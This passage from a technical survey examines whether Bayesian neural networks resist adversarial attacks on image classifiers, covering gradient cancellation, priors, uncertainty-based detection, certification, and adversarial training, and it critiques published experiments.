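Suppose, for illustration, that a hidden unit's weights have independent Gaussian distributions with mean zero and equal variance. Let $r$ be the length of the image as a vector and $s$ the length of an orthogonal perturbation. The unit's average output is proportional to $r$ before the perturbation and to $\sqrt{r^2 + s^2}$ after it, so it rises by a factor of

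$$\sqrt{1 + s^2/r^2} \approx 1 + \frac{s^2}{2r^2} \quad \text{for small } s$$

An average MNIST image has $r \approx 9.3$. If 700 directions are free, as in the earlier illustrative model, the effect is:

| Change in each free direction | s/r | Rise in average output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.29 | 4% |
| 0.3 | 0.86 | 32% |
| Gaussian noise with standard deviation 3 | 8.6 | 760% |

Cancellation dominates while $s$ is much smaller than $r$, and noise dominates once they are comparable. The last row corresponds to one of the corruptions that Izmailov and colleagues tested. An attack at $\epsilon = 0.1$ is still mostly in the range where cancellation helps, but one at $\epsilon = 0.3$, the size Feng and colleagues used for MNIST, is not, so the theorem gives a weaker guarantee there.

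If the average is over the exact posterior, an attacker still can't make this effect larger by choosing a particular direction off the data subspace. The reflection argument works for any rotation that leaves the subspace fixed, so in a fully connected network the mean prediction depends on how far the input moves off the subspace, not on the direction. Random noise of the same length off the subspace is therefore just as damaging. With a finite set of sampled networks, the symmetry is only approximate, and the attacker can again look for directions in which the sampled weights happen to align.

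Convolutional networks have fewer free directions because each first-layer filter takes only a small patch of the image as input. Izmailov and colleagues show that the posterior matches the prior only in directions that are constant across all patches. A 5 by 5 greyscale patch has 25 dimensions, compared with 784 for the whole image. Because there is less for the posterior to average away, the 2024 convolutional networks test the mechanism less directly than fully connected ones.

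According to Izmailov and colleagues, models that are linear in their parameters, including Gaussian processes in regression, usually avoid the problem because their MAP and mean predictions coincide. This removes the disadvantage relative to MAP, but the prediction can still change off the subspace, as it did for the infinitely wide ReLU network in the earlier example with two observations.

### The assumed noise level

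In the 2022 regression on the line $x_1 = x_2$, the largest orthogonal gradients rose at every width as the assumed noise $\sigma$ fell. Bortolussi and colleagues take this as a sign that more uncertainty makes predictions more robust. But if the reflection argument applies, the exact average is zero for every $\sigma$, and the differences must come from sampling. Reducing $\sigma$ from 0.4 to 0.1 makes the log-likelihood 16 times as curved, so HMC needs steps about a quarter as long. For the 64-unit networks whose predictions they plot, Bortolussi and colleagues changed $\sigma$ but no other training setting, so the networks with low $\sigma$ may be further from convergence.

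Lowering the temperature of the posterior also reduces uncertainty, but unlike a smaller $\sigma$, it narrows the free directions too. It raises the whole posterior density to the power $1/T$ with $T$ below 1, so at $T = 0.01$ a free weight has a tenth of its prior spread. Izmailov and colleagues' HMC study found that lower temperatures made BNNs significantly more robust to noisy images. In the later work on covariate shift, $T = 0.01$ helped with some kinds of noise but hurt on brighter and striped images, with little gain overall.

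### Narrow and wide priors

Blaas and Roberts (2021), in *The Effect of Prior Lipschitz Continuity on the Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether a narrower prior makes a BNN harder to attack. Their argument uses the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that caused it. A smaller constant puts a tighter limit on how much a perturbation of a given size can change the output. They prove that, under mean-field VI, an upper bound on this constant decreases as the prior variance decreases.

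The networks were small, with three hidden layers, and were trained on 5,000 images. They were attacked on 1,000 test images with three versions of PGD at $\epsilon = 0.1$. The figures are averages over five random seeds.

| Dataset and prior variance | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Loss under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.01 | 11.3 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 2.3 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.7 | 94.5 | 23.6 | 3.6 |
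| MNIST, 1 | 100.0 | 94.8 | 30.9 | 6.6 |
| MNIST, 10 | 99.1 | 93.3 | 20.5 | 18.5 |
| Fashion MNIST, 0.01 | 10.5 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 2.3 |
| Fashion MNIST, 0.1 | 91.2 | 83.4 | 6.2 | 6.9 |
| Fashion MNIST, 1 | 94.6 | 82.7 | 8.3 | 19.0 |
| Fashion MNIST, 10 | 87.9 | 80.5 | 8.8 | 17.5 |

With the narrowest prior, the network's output doesn't depend on its input, so no attack can change its prediction, and it is no more accurate than guessing. This is the clearest case in which robustness and accuracy conflict, but we can learn little from it about useful networks.

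Among the networks that learned something, the results differ by dataset. On MNIST, accuracy under attack rises with both training and test accuracy, and the prior with variance 1 gives the highest value for all three measures. On Fashion MNIST, accuracy under attack rises as test accuracy falls. Each dataset has only three useful priors, and three points would fall in any given order by chance one time in six. These are among the few figures available for comparing a BNN's training accuracy with its robustness, and they don't establish a link in either direction.

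Narrower priors mostly reduced the loss under attack, but this is weak evidence of robustness. The loss depends on how confident the network is in its wrong answers, and a network that gives all ten classes equal probability always has a loss of 2.3. Shrinking the logits also lowers the Lipschitz constant without moving the boundary between classes. Blaas and Roberts consider a similar explanation, that the prior changes both the Lipschitz constant and the margin between the top two classes, but they think the nearly steady trend in the loss is evidence against it.

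Accuracy is also a poor guide to choosing the prior. In the HMC study, Izmailov and colleagues found that a wide range of prior variances gave good accuracy, and every value they tried beat ordinary training. They suggest that a wide prior favours networks whose probabilities are already saturated, so widening it further changes little. For some test images, the probability their samples gave the true class alternated between near 1 and near 0. Saturation can also leave an attacker with zero gradients, so a wide prior may make a network look robust when it is not.

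A prior can instead constrain the free directions. Izmailov and colleagues propose a first-layer prior with variance $c\,\lambda_i + \delta$ along the $i$-th principal component of the training inputs, where $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the data along that component, $c$ sets the scale and $\delta$ is a small constant. Weights along directions absent from the data then have almost no spread. On corrupted images, this prior brought the performance of BNNs close to that of ensembles of ordinary networks, though some weaknesses remained. It should also help against attacks in these directions, because every sampled network would have a small orthogonal gradient and robustness would depend little on gradients cancelling across samples.

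*Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* gives each hidden unit a shared budget of variance and divides it among the unit's incoming weights:

$$w_{jk} \sim N(0,\; \tau^2 \lambda_j^2 \xi_{jk}), \qquad \sum_k \xi_{jk} = 1$$

Here $\tau$ sets the scale for the layer, $\lambda_j$ the scale for unit $j$, and $\xi_{jk}$ the share that goes to input $k$. If most of the total goes to informative inputs, little is left for the rest. The weight on an unused input is no longer independent of the other weights, so its posterior can be narrower than its prior.

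The paper reports that networks with these priors are robust to adversarial attack. Its FGSM test on a small table of breast cancer data can show only that individual networks are less fragile, which could well result from smaller weights on uninformative inputs. Testing the BNN's actual prediction would require repeating the comparison on image data, with PGD attacks on the mean prediction.

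## Can the network's own uncertainty expose adversarial inputs?

The tests so far required the BNN to assign a class to every input. If it could instead reject inputs with high predictive uncertainty, wrong labels on those inputs would do no harm. Rejection catches many attacks that target only the label, but attacks that also target the uncertainty have mostly evaded it. An HMC network on MNIST is a partial exception.

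### Total and model uncertainty

Entropy measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability over the classes:

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

It is zero if one class has all the probability and 0.69 if two classes have half each. The total uncertainty of a BNN is the entropy of its mean prediction. Part of it can come from ambiguous inputs, such as a digit that could be a 1 or a 7, about which every sampled network is unsure. Subtracting the average entropy of the individual networks leaves the model uncertainty, which measures how much the networks disagree:

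$$\text{model uncertainty} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(p_i)$$

| Probability of class 1 from two sampled networks | Total uncertainty | Model uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.64 |

The user picks one of these measures and a threshold, and the BNN rejects every input above the threshold.

Model uncertainty comes from disagreement among the sampled networks, the same disagreement that averages out in the cancellation argument. In the two-weight model, moving from (1, 1) to (0.9, 1.1) leaves the mean prediction at 1, but their outputs have a standard deviation of 0.14. Moving along the data line to (0.9, 0.9) changes the mean prediction but creates no disagreement. So the spread reveals only the moves that don't change the mean prediction.

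Smith and Gal (2018) also point out in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* that model uncertainty can never exceed total uncertainty, so an attack that makes the mean prediction confidently wrong lowers both. With two classes, if the mean prediction gives the wrong class a probability of 0.99, neither measure can be above 0.06.

### Conditions under which a model has no adversarial examples

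The same two researchers made the theoretical case for detection. Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, count an input as adversarial only if the model classifies it confidently, say with a probability above 0.9. Their theorem covers two classes and has two conditions:

1. The model classifies every training point correctly with probability 1, and it has all the symmetries of the data. If shifting an image never changes its label, shifting it must not change the output either. The training set then effectively includes every shifted copy.
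2. The model uncertainty is above 0.33, the entropy of a 90–10 prediction, everywhere outside small balls around these points. Inside the balls the prediction stays confident.

The proof uses the continuity of the network's output, which gives each training point a ball around it in which the prediction is confident and correct. Outside the balls, model uncertainty is above 0.33. Total uncertainty is at least as large, so neither class can have a probability above 0.9.

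Most of the difficulty lies in satisfying the proof's conditions. Gal and Smith stress that they do not prove that any BNN satisfies them, and taken literally, none does. By continuity, the prediction at the edge of a ball is still at least 90% confident, so its total uncertainty is at most 0.33, yet the condition requires more than 0.33 there. Lowering the threshold for model uncertainty outside the balls to 0.20 fixes this, and the proof still rules out wrong predictions made with a probability above 0.95.

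The symmetries are a harder problem, because nobody can list all the changes that leave the label of a real photograph intact. A model that lacks some of these symmetries can still be safe, but it will reject valid inputs. The balls may also be tiny, since continuity guarantees that they exist but doesn't guarantee their size. Verifying the uncertainty condition would require checking the whole input space, and a search can find violations but can't show that there are none.

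Gal and Smith did find violations. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, to map MNIST onto a plane, then searched the plane for points far from the data where a dropout network was still confident. These "holes" decoded into meaningless images. In a test of only 15 such images, the network gave 76% a class probability above 0.9. HMC showed no such holes on the same map.

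They also attacked an HMC network trained on 5,000 synthetic images of three digits, using an iterative attack with momentum. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, the attack changed 14% of the HMC network's labels and random noise changed 10%, compared with 52% and 3% for an ordinary network. At $\epsilon = 0.2$, the figures were 32% and 23% for HMC, and 97% and 3% for the ordinary network. The HMC network was also much less certain about the perturbed images. But the attacker estimated each gradient from a single posterior sample and didn't try to lower the uncertainty. The attack may have been weak, since it did not change many more of the HMC network's labels than noise did. Noise also changed three to eight times as many labels for the HMC network as for the ordinary one, which is a poor sign for the HMC network's robustness.

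### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

The data manifold is known exactly in the synthetic problem from *Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer et al., 2018), where a classifier has to tell which of two spheres, one inside the other, a point is on. *Bayesian Adversarial Spheres* (Bekasov and Murray, 2018) used this problem with 500 dimensions and only 1,000 training points. Its model was logistic regression on the squared coordinates, which has one weight per dimension and can represent the right answer exactly. Bekasov and Murray sampled the posterior with slice sampling, which, like HMC, samples from the exact posterior if it runs long enough.

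The attacker could move anywhere on a sphere and looked for the point where the network gave the wrong class the highest probability. All these errors are therefore on the data manifold, where the cancellation of orthogonal gradients gives no protection. In a two-class problem, once the wrong class's probability exceeds one half, raising it further also lowers total uncertainty, so the attack also targeted the detector.

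| Method | Average probability of the true class, ordinary points | Highest wrong-class probability found | Same points, newly drawn ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single fitted model | 1.000 | 0.999 | – |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.957 |
| Variational inference | 0.991 | 0.606 | 0.516 |
| Slice sampling | 0.976 | 0.558 | 0.205 |
| Slice sampling, symmetric prior | 1.000 | 0.341 | 0.301 |

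The single model misclassified fewer than one in 100,000 ordinary points, but the attacker still found a point that it got wrong with near certainty. The model's accuracy did not reveal this weakness. The same kind of model had no such points when trained on a much larger dataset.

With slice sampling, the network still mislabels the worst point, but it gives the wrong class a probability of only 0.558, which makes the error detectable. A rule that rejects predictions with less than 60% confidence would reject this point. It would reject at most 6% of ordinary points, because the wrong class has an average probability of only 0.024 on them. This is the best finite-data evidence for detection, though a better search might have found a worse point. Bekasov and Murray worked around vanishing gradients and unstable optimisation.

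The bootstrap ensemble barely helped. The attacker's points also fooled a second ensemble trained the same way, so the attack exploited the training method rather than a particular set of models. Many boundaries separate 1,000 points in 500 dimensions, but a fitting procedure probably produces similar ones each time. Carbone and colleagues expected a different weakness, a lack of variation off the manifold.

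With slice sampling, by contrast, the wrong-class probability fell from 0.558 to 0.205 when Bekasov and Murray drew new samples, so much of the error was specific to the 1,000 samples the attack had targeted.

Only the last row of the table shows robustness in the ordinary sense, because even the worst point found gets the right label. The prior used there favours equal weights, which makes the boundary a sphere. This prior is close to Gal and Smith's symmetry condition, and Bekasov and Murray could choose it because they knew the correct boundary in advance. A closer fit to the posterior didn't always help. A more flexible variational method captured the large weights that the simpler one missed, but its worst error was higher, at 0.678.

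### Cats and dogs

Smith and Gal also tested real photographs, using a ResNet trained on ImageNet. They added dropout before a new final layer and trained the network to tell cats from dogs. They measured detection by the AUC, the probability that a random adversarial image has higher uncertainty than a random harmless one. A measure no better than chance scores 0.5.

Over all the attacked images, model uncertainty scored between 0.53 and 0.73, and total uncertainty between 0.05 and 0.48. The iterative attacks made the network more confident than it was on ordinary photographs, so a rule that rejects images with high total uncertainty would have rejected mostly harmless ones. Smith and Gal interpreted the model uncertainty results as support for detection, but conceded that attacks on dropout networks still succeeded.

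Feng and colleagues found errors in the code for this experiment as well. The harmless images included noisy copies, and the code clipped their pixel values to between 0 and 1 on a scale that ran to 255. This made the noisy copies nearly identical, and the model's uncertainty on them was very low. If half the harmless images were noisy copies, a measure that could not tell adversarial from ordinary photographs would still have an AUC of $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$, slightly more than the best published result.

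The code also left the normalisation layers in training mode and applied the softmax twice during the attack. After Feng and colleagues corrected the errors, ten steps of PGD against the label alone made detection no better than chance, and model uncertainty had no advantage over total uncertainty. A stronger attack began with dropout switched off, then used 40 steps to lower the uncertainty. It cut accuracy to 2% and also evaded the detector.

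### Attacks that aim at the uncertainty

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) had already tested ten detectors. One ran the network 30 times with dropout and rejected an image if the outputs varied too much. It caught 75% of adversarial images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 when the attack was not designed to evade it.

Their first attempt to fool the classifier and the detector together did poorly, and the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial inputs. That result was due more to the attack's loss function than to the strength of the detector. The detector's score depended on probabilities, which vary over several orders of magnitude, so gradient descent could not balance it against the other terms in the loss. They then switched to a different loss and report that attacks adapted in this way defeated all ten detectors. Smith and Gal read the same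 results more generously and called dropout a partial exception.

They also found that a detector based on principal components seemed to work on MNIST because typical attacks brighten border pixels that are nearly always black. Brightening these pixels also makes the predictions of a BNN's sampled networks differ, but an attacker can avoid that warning by leaving the border unchanged.

Gaussian processes (GPs) let researchers test uncertainty without the noise that comes from sampling a finite set of networks. *How Wrong Am I?* (Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues, 2017) found that simple uncertainty thresholds rejected adversarial examples in many scenarios. In *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings* (2018), Grosse, Smith and colleagues attacked these thresholds. They searched for the smallest change that made a GP classifier wrong with about 95% confidence but no more uncertain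 than on the original input, and the search succeeded every time.

Evading the uncertainty check required almost no additional change to the images. On two MNIST tasks, the average change was 0.053 and 0.029 without the check, and 0.053 and 0.030 with it. The examples also transferred to BNNs, which misclassified many of them with high confidence and low uncertainty. Images made on an ordinary network did not have this effect, and the BNN was generally less confident when it misclassified them. The tasks were small, with two classes and 750 samples for the GP, but the results clearly show that detecting images made on an ordinary network is an easy test for a BNN.

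### Selective accuracy in the 2024 tests

Feng and colleagues tested detection on an equal mix of clean and attacked images. The BNN rejects images starting with those it is most uncertain about, and selective accuracy is its accuracy on the images that remain. They averaged selective accuracy over rejection rates from 0% to 99%.

Suppose half the images are attacked, and the network classifies every clean image correctly and every attacked one wrongly, so accuracy starts at 50%. A perfect detector rejects all the attacked images first, raising accuracy to 100% once half the images are gone. The worst detector rejects all the clean ones first, lowering it to 0%. Random rejection leaves it at 50%. Averaged across all rejection rates, the best possible accuracy is about 84.7% and the worst about 15.3%. Feng and colleagues give 87.5% and 12.5%, which treats the accuracy curves as straight lines.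 But after a perfect detector has rejected 25 of 100 images, 50 of the remaining 75 are correct, so accuracy is 67% rather than the 75% a straight line would give.

Besides ordinary PGD, they used an attack called PGD+, which spends 40 steps on the label and another 40 on lowering total uncertainty. The average selective accuracies of the small convolutional networks were:

| Network | MNIST, PGD | MNIST, PGD+ | Fashion MNIST, PGD | Fashion MNIST, PGD+ |
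|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 63.2 | 60.2 | 47.7 | 41.3 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 24.6 | 27.3 | 31.9 | 28.9 |
| Mean-field VI | 35.3 | 20.3 | 30.7 | 24.9 |
| Function-space VI | 38.8 | 17.5 | 30.9 | 24.2 |

With the three methods that need less compute, even PGD against the label alone made the networks less uncertain about attacked images than clean ones, so rejecting uncertain images made accuracy worse. On CIFAR-10 their averages were between 19.7% and 22.9%. FGSM was too weak to have this effect.

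Feng and colleagues are too harsh on HMC when they describe all the methods as failing and coming close to the minimum. On MNIST, HMC's uncertainty still helped to pick out attacked images, even when the attack targeted the uncertainty. On Fashion MNIST, HMC did worse than random rejection, though better than the other methods.

Exact inference may explain the gap, but the experiment can't establish that. The HMC network learned from only 10,000 MNIST images, and a posterior based on less data is wider, so networks drawn from it disagree more, whatever method computes it. The sampler's path length was also only 0.02, so under a standard Gaussian prior its samples may be far from the exact posterior.

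The attack may also have been less suited to HMC. It used 10 posterior samples per step, and if HMC samples differ more from one another than VI samples do, 10 of them represent the mean prediction less well. PGD+ also did worse than plain PGD against dropout on MNIST, so it was not the strongest possible attack. So 60.2% is an upper limit on what this HMC detector would keep against the best attack. A fair comparison would train every method on the same 10,000 images and run the attack with all 100 samples until the uncertainty stops falling.

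### Making the network accept or refuse the wrong things

An attacker can also manipulate uncertainty without changing any label. Feng and colleagues mixed digits with pictures of clothing, which a digit classifier should reject, and slightly altered the clothing pictures to lower the uncertainty. Average selective accuracy fell to 47.2% for HMC and to between 15.5% and 20.0% for the other methods. Those other methods now rejected nearly all the real digits before the clothing.

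Arce and colleagues instead raised the uncertainty on genuine digits so that a small variational BNN would reject them. They found this easier than lowering it on out-of-distribution images. If a system hands rejected cases to a person, an attacker may want to overload that person with rejections. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) traces such attacks to Galil and El-Yaniv, and notes that later versions don't need the true labels.

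### Newer detection results

Recent work doesn't settle which measure to use. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024) reports that model uncertainty was worse than total uncertainty at detecting FGSM images but was the best measure for detecting PGD images. It also tests the reverse rule, which flags images with unusually low uncertainty. That rule would have fit Smith and Gal's total-uncertainty results, but an attacker who knows about it can evade it by stopping before the network becomes too confident.

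*USAD* (2026) presents an uncertainty-aware statistical detector. Against the basic iterative method, a close relative of PGD, it detected 20% of attacks at the smallest perturbation size, 63% at twice that size and 96% at three times. These rates are high for small perturbations, but the attack is a standard one, and the 2017 dropout detector also did well until Carlini and Wagner adapted their loss to it. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) includes harder tests for variational BNNs, using PGD+ and an attack that maximises the prediction's entropy.

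## Does Bayesian inference add robustness to certified or adversarially trained networks?

Adversarial training makes BNNs much harder to attack, and certificates can prove part of that robustness. But there is little evidence that Bayesian inference itself makes them more robust, because the clearest experiments compare BNNs only with other BNNs.

### What a certificate proves

When an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. A certificate rules this out by proving that no input change of size up to $\epsilon$ alters the result. It gives a lower bound on robustness, while attacks give only upper bounds.

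For a BNN, the proof can be about the individual networks or about their average. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, bound the probability that a network drawn from the posterior is robust by itself:

$$P_{\text{safe}} = \Pr_{w \sim p(w \mid D)}\big(\text{network } w \text{ keeps the class for every } \tilde x \text{ within } \epsilon \text{ of } x\big)$$

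Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023) also bound the mean prediction in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*. They look for the lowest average probability that the right class can have at any point within $\epsilon$ of the original input.

Robustness of most sampled networks doesn't imply robustness of the mean prediction, or vice versa. Suppose 90% of the sampled networks give the right class a probability of 0.52 at some attacked input and the rest give it 0.02. Then 90% of the networks are correct, but the mean probability over all of them is 0.47, so the BNN is wrong. In the two-weight model, by contrast, the mean prediction stays at 0.9 or above when each coordinate of the input (1, 1) changes by at most 0.1, but only 52% of the networks in the posterior do, because the others have orthogonal gradients that are too large.

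### Boxes of inputs and boxes of weights

Certificates for ordinary networks often use interval bounds, which are calculated by starting with the range of values each pixel can take and computing the range of each unit, layer by layer. If the lowest possible score of the right class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class, no attack within $\epsilon$ can succeed.

A BNN's weights vary too, so Wicker and colleagues give them ranges as well. If a weight lies between −0.1 and 0.3 and its input lies between 0.9 and 1.1, their product lies between −0.11 and 0.33. The extremes are always at the corners, so four multiplications are enough. The 2020 method for bounding $P_{\text{safe}}$ is:

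1. Draw a setting of the weights from the posterior.
2. Put a box around it by allowing every weight to move by a fixed margin.
3. Propagate the input ranges and weight ranges through the network together.
4. Keep the box if every network in it is safe for every allowed input.
5. Repeat, then add up the posterior probabilities of the boxes, after merging any that overlap.

With mean-field VI, the probability of a box is a product with one factor per weight. If weight $j$ has mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $s_j$ and the box runs from $l_j$ to $u_j$, it is

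$$\prod_j \left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{u_j - \mu_j}{s_j}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{l_j - \mu_j}{s_j}\right)\right]$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian.

This product shrinks quickly as the number of weights grows. A network with two hidden layers of 256 units has about 270,000 weights on MNIST. To cover 90% of its posterior with 10,000 equally probable boxes, each box would have to extend more than four standard deviations either side of the mean for a typical weight. Every network in such a box has to pass the test, which is realistic only if the posterior is very narrow, so the method works best on BNNs that are close to a single network.

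Interval bounds are also loose because they ignore that the units in a layer depend on the same inputs. Linear bounds enclose each unit between two linear functions instead of two constants. In a 2020 aircraft collision test, linear bounds raised one lower bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$ from 0.970 to 0.987 but took about five times as long. *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) proposes enlarging each weight box step by step as long as it still passes, so the user doesn't have to guess one margin for all boxes.

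### How large the certified perturbations are

Certificates for BNNs trained in the ordinary way cover only tiny changes to an image. In 2020, Wicker and colleagues used $\epsilon = 0.025$ for MNIST networks with one hidden layer and $\epsilon = 0.001$ for networks with two. MNIST stores each pixel as one of 256 grey levels, which are about 0.004 apart, so a certificate at $\epsilon = 0.001$ doesn't cover even a one-level change to a single pixel.

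Larger perturbations have required a different kind of training. In *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness*, Wicker, Chen and colleagues (2021) built the interval bounds into the likelihood. The 2023 work also combined certification with adversarial training for its test on traffic signs.

| Data | Training | Perturbation size | Certified result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two hidden layers of 256 units | Ordinary VI | 0.001 | $P_{\text{safe}}$ above 0.9 for over half of 100 images |
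| MNIST | Robust likelihood | 0.1 | Robust accuracy up to 75% |
| Fashion MNIST | Robust likelihood | 0.1 | Robust accuracy up to 73% |
| CIFAR-10 | Robust likelihood | 1/255 | Robust accuracy up to 50% |
| Traffic signs, two classes | Adversarial training | 2/255 | Right class at 0.81 or above for one example image |

The results for MNIST and Fashion MNIST at $\epsilon = 0.1$ are substantial, because undefended BNNs fail on Fashion MNIST at this $\epsilon$ under corrected attacks. But they don't show that a BNN is more robust than an ordinary network. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, an ordinary network trained with TRADES kept 98.7% accuracy on MNIST after PGD at the same $\epsilon$. That figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy, while the BNN's 75% is a lower bound, so the two figures can't be used to rank the networks.

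The 2023 work also certified a collision avoidance system of 40 small BNNs by dividing its whole input space into 1.8 million regions. It counted a region as safe if $P_{\text{safe}}$ was above 0.98 and unsafe if it was below 0.05. By this standard, 74% was safe, 21% was unsafe, and the rest was undecided. The system's accuracy was 92%, so roughly 13% to 18% of its decisions were correct but not robust. About 54% of the regions for advisories to turn sharply were certified safe, compared with 78% to 80% for the other advisories. Wicker and colleagues suspect that the sharp-turn advisories had less training data.

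These figures don't seem possible for a Gaussian posterior with the stated settings. Even with only 1,000 weights, five boxes that extend 2.5 standard deviations in each direction would together hold less than 0.01% of the posterior's probability. The figures may come from the HMC networks, whose posterior the method treats as a finite set of samples. If so, a $P_{\text{safe}}$ above 0.98 would mean only that every sampled network passed.

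### These certificates can't detect cancellation

In the same system, HMC networks had a higher certified lower bound on the mean prediction than VI networks. Wicker and colleagues took this as support for earlier findings that HMC is more robust. But the bound has a form that leaves out the benefit of averaging. For boxes $J_1, J_2, \dots$ of weights, the lower bound on the right class's average probability is

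$$\sum_i P(J_i)\, \min_{\tilde x,\; w \in J_i} f_y(\tilde x, w)$$

The minimum is inside the sum, so each box gets its own worst input. A real attacker has to choose one input for all the networks, and the cancellation argument depends on this restriction.

In the two-weight model, averaging the networks' separate worst outputs gives 0.86, while the lowest mean prediction is 0.90. The gap is much larger with many inputs. In the earlier illustrative model with 700 dead inputs, this kind of bound would allow a shift of 2.0 at $\epsilon = 0.1$, regardless of how many samples the BNN averages. The true shift with 250 samples is 0.13.

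The higher bound for HMC is therefore not evidence of cancellation. The individual HMC networks could have been more robust, or the difference could come from how the bounds are computed. The VI bound assigns the right class zero probability in any part of the posterior outside the boxes, while the HMC bound covers every one of a finite set of samples. The prior variances also differed (2.5 for HMC and 0.5 for VI), and the comparison did not include an ordinary network.

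For regression, linear bounds would allow a fairer certificate, because one could average the linear functions of all the sampled networks before looking for the single worst input. In the two-weight model, this gives the correct value, 0.90.

### Adversarial training in the variational objective

Liu and colleagues (2018) brought adversarial training to BNNs in *Adv-BNN*. As Feng and colleagues describe it, the method replaces the training inputs in the variational objective with attacked ones and adds a regularisation term. Without that extra term, the quantity to maximise is

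$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid \tilde x_i, w)\Big] - \mathrm{KL}\left(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\right)$$

where $\tilde x_i$ is the attacked version of training image $x_i$. The idea was that random weights would help adversarial training.

Roland Zimmermann published a comment on the paper in 2019. According to Feng and colleagues, he found that robustness fell significantly when the attack followed the expected gradient, which is the gradient averaged over many draws of the weights. The gradient from a single draw is partly noise, and averaging over more draws makes the signs of the estimated gradient more reliable.

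Even the corrected attack may have been too weak, because it used the expected gradient, which Feng and colleagues consider weaker than the gradient of the loss on the mean prediction. They add that the remaining robustness may come entirely from adversarial training.

Doan and colleagues (2022) found that training a BNN directly on attacked inputs, as Adv-BNN does, can make the posterior collapse onto a single mode. The sampled networks are then nearly identical, so the BNN behaves much like one adversarially trained network. They proposed an "information gain" objective to prevent this. Uchendu and colleagues also trained BNNs on attacked inputs, and Feng and colleagues describe the improvement as small.

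### A likelihood that includes the worst case

Wicker and colleagues changed the likelihood instead of the data in 2021. In its simplest form, their robust likelihood is a weighted average of the probability that a network gives the right class on the original image and the lowest probability it gives anywhere within $\epsilon$:

$$p_{\text{robust}}(y \mid x, w) = \lambda\, f_y(x, w) + (1 - \lambda) \min_{\tilde x} f_y(\tilde x, w)$$

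Finding the exact minimum is too hard for large networks, so the method uses a lower bound from interval propagation instead. This avoids a weakness of Adv-BNN, which relies on PGD to find the worst input during training and may leave the network open to other attacks. The likelihood works with HMC and several kinds of VI.

Take two networks and set $\lambda = 0.5$:

| | Original image | Worst case | Robust likelihood |
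|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.625 |
| Network 2 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

With 100 images like this one, the ordinary likelihood is about 200 times higher for network 1, but the robust likelihood is about $2 \times 10^{13}$ times higher for network 2. The robust likelihood therefore moves the posterior to weights that are individually robust, without needing cancellation between networks. Training an ordinary network to maximise the robust likelihood would also favour network 2.

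The largest perturbation that Wicker and colleagues could certify was twice as large with the robust likelihood as with the ordinary one. Both likelihoods were used to train BNNs, so this comparison measures the benefit of the robust likelihood rather than the benefit of having a posterior.

Feng and colleagues also found the double softmax and the averaged gradients in the attack code for this paper. With that code, HMC had a robust accuracy of 40% on Fashion MNIST at $\epsilon = 0.1$, whereas Feng and colleagues would expect around 6%. These errors don't affect the certified accuracies, which don't depend on an attack.

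### Training against a random attacker

*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (October 2025) treats the attacker's behaviour as another unknown. Arce and colleagues model it with a distribution $p(\tilde x \mid x, w)$, which they call the adversarial channel, over the changed inputs an attacker might produce. This approach leads to two kinds of defence.

The first method works during training and replaces the likelihood of a label with its average probability over the attacks that the channel might produce. Arce and colleagues tried channels that add noise to one-step attacks, mix several attacks, or use another network that learns to attack the classifier.

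The second works at prediction time and is a form of purification, which tries to undo the attack. It takes a sample of training images, estimates how likely each one is to have been turned into the observed input by an attack, and averages the BNN's predictions on them, weighted by those probabilities. The "online" version also gives more weight to posterior samples that explain the observed input better. On MNIST it took 2.5 seconds per image, compared with 1.6 milliseconds for ordinary prediction.

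In the MNIST tests, $\epsilon = 2$ limits the length of the whole change to the image, so an attacker who spreads the change evenly can alter each pixel by about 0.07. All the models are convolutional BNNs trained with VI, and the figures are percentages of images classified correctly.

| Defence | Clean | One-step PGD | PGD, 50 steps | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 32 | 6 | 53 |
| Standard adversarial training | 87 | 44 | 14 | 60 |
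| Noisy one-step attacks, half the inputs | 96 | 81 | 67 | 84 |
| Mixture of attacks | 97 | 86 | 70 | 87 |
| Learned attacks, half the inputs | 96 | 81 | 60 | 83 |
| Learned attacks, all inputs | 59 | 54 | 47 | 55 |
| Online purification | 89 | 83 | 81 | 84 |

PGD does more damage than PGD+ here because the second half of this version of PGD+ raises the network's uncertainty, which can push a misclassified image back towards the boundary between classes. In the tests by Feng and colleagues, the second half lowered uncertainty instead.

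The undefended BNN fails, as BNNs did in the 2024 tests, and training against random attacks helps a lot. The gain over standard adversarial training may be partly due to a poorly tuned baseline. That baseline differs from the third row mainly in lacking noise, but it loses nine points of clean accuracy and keeps only 14% after PGD. The 81% for purification is convincing only if the attacker accounted for the purification step.

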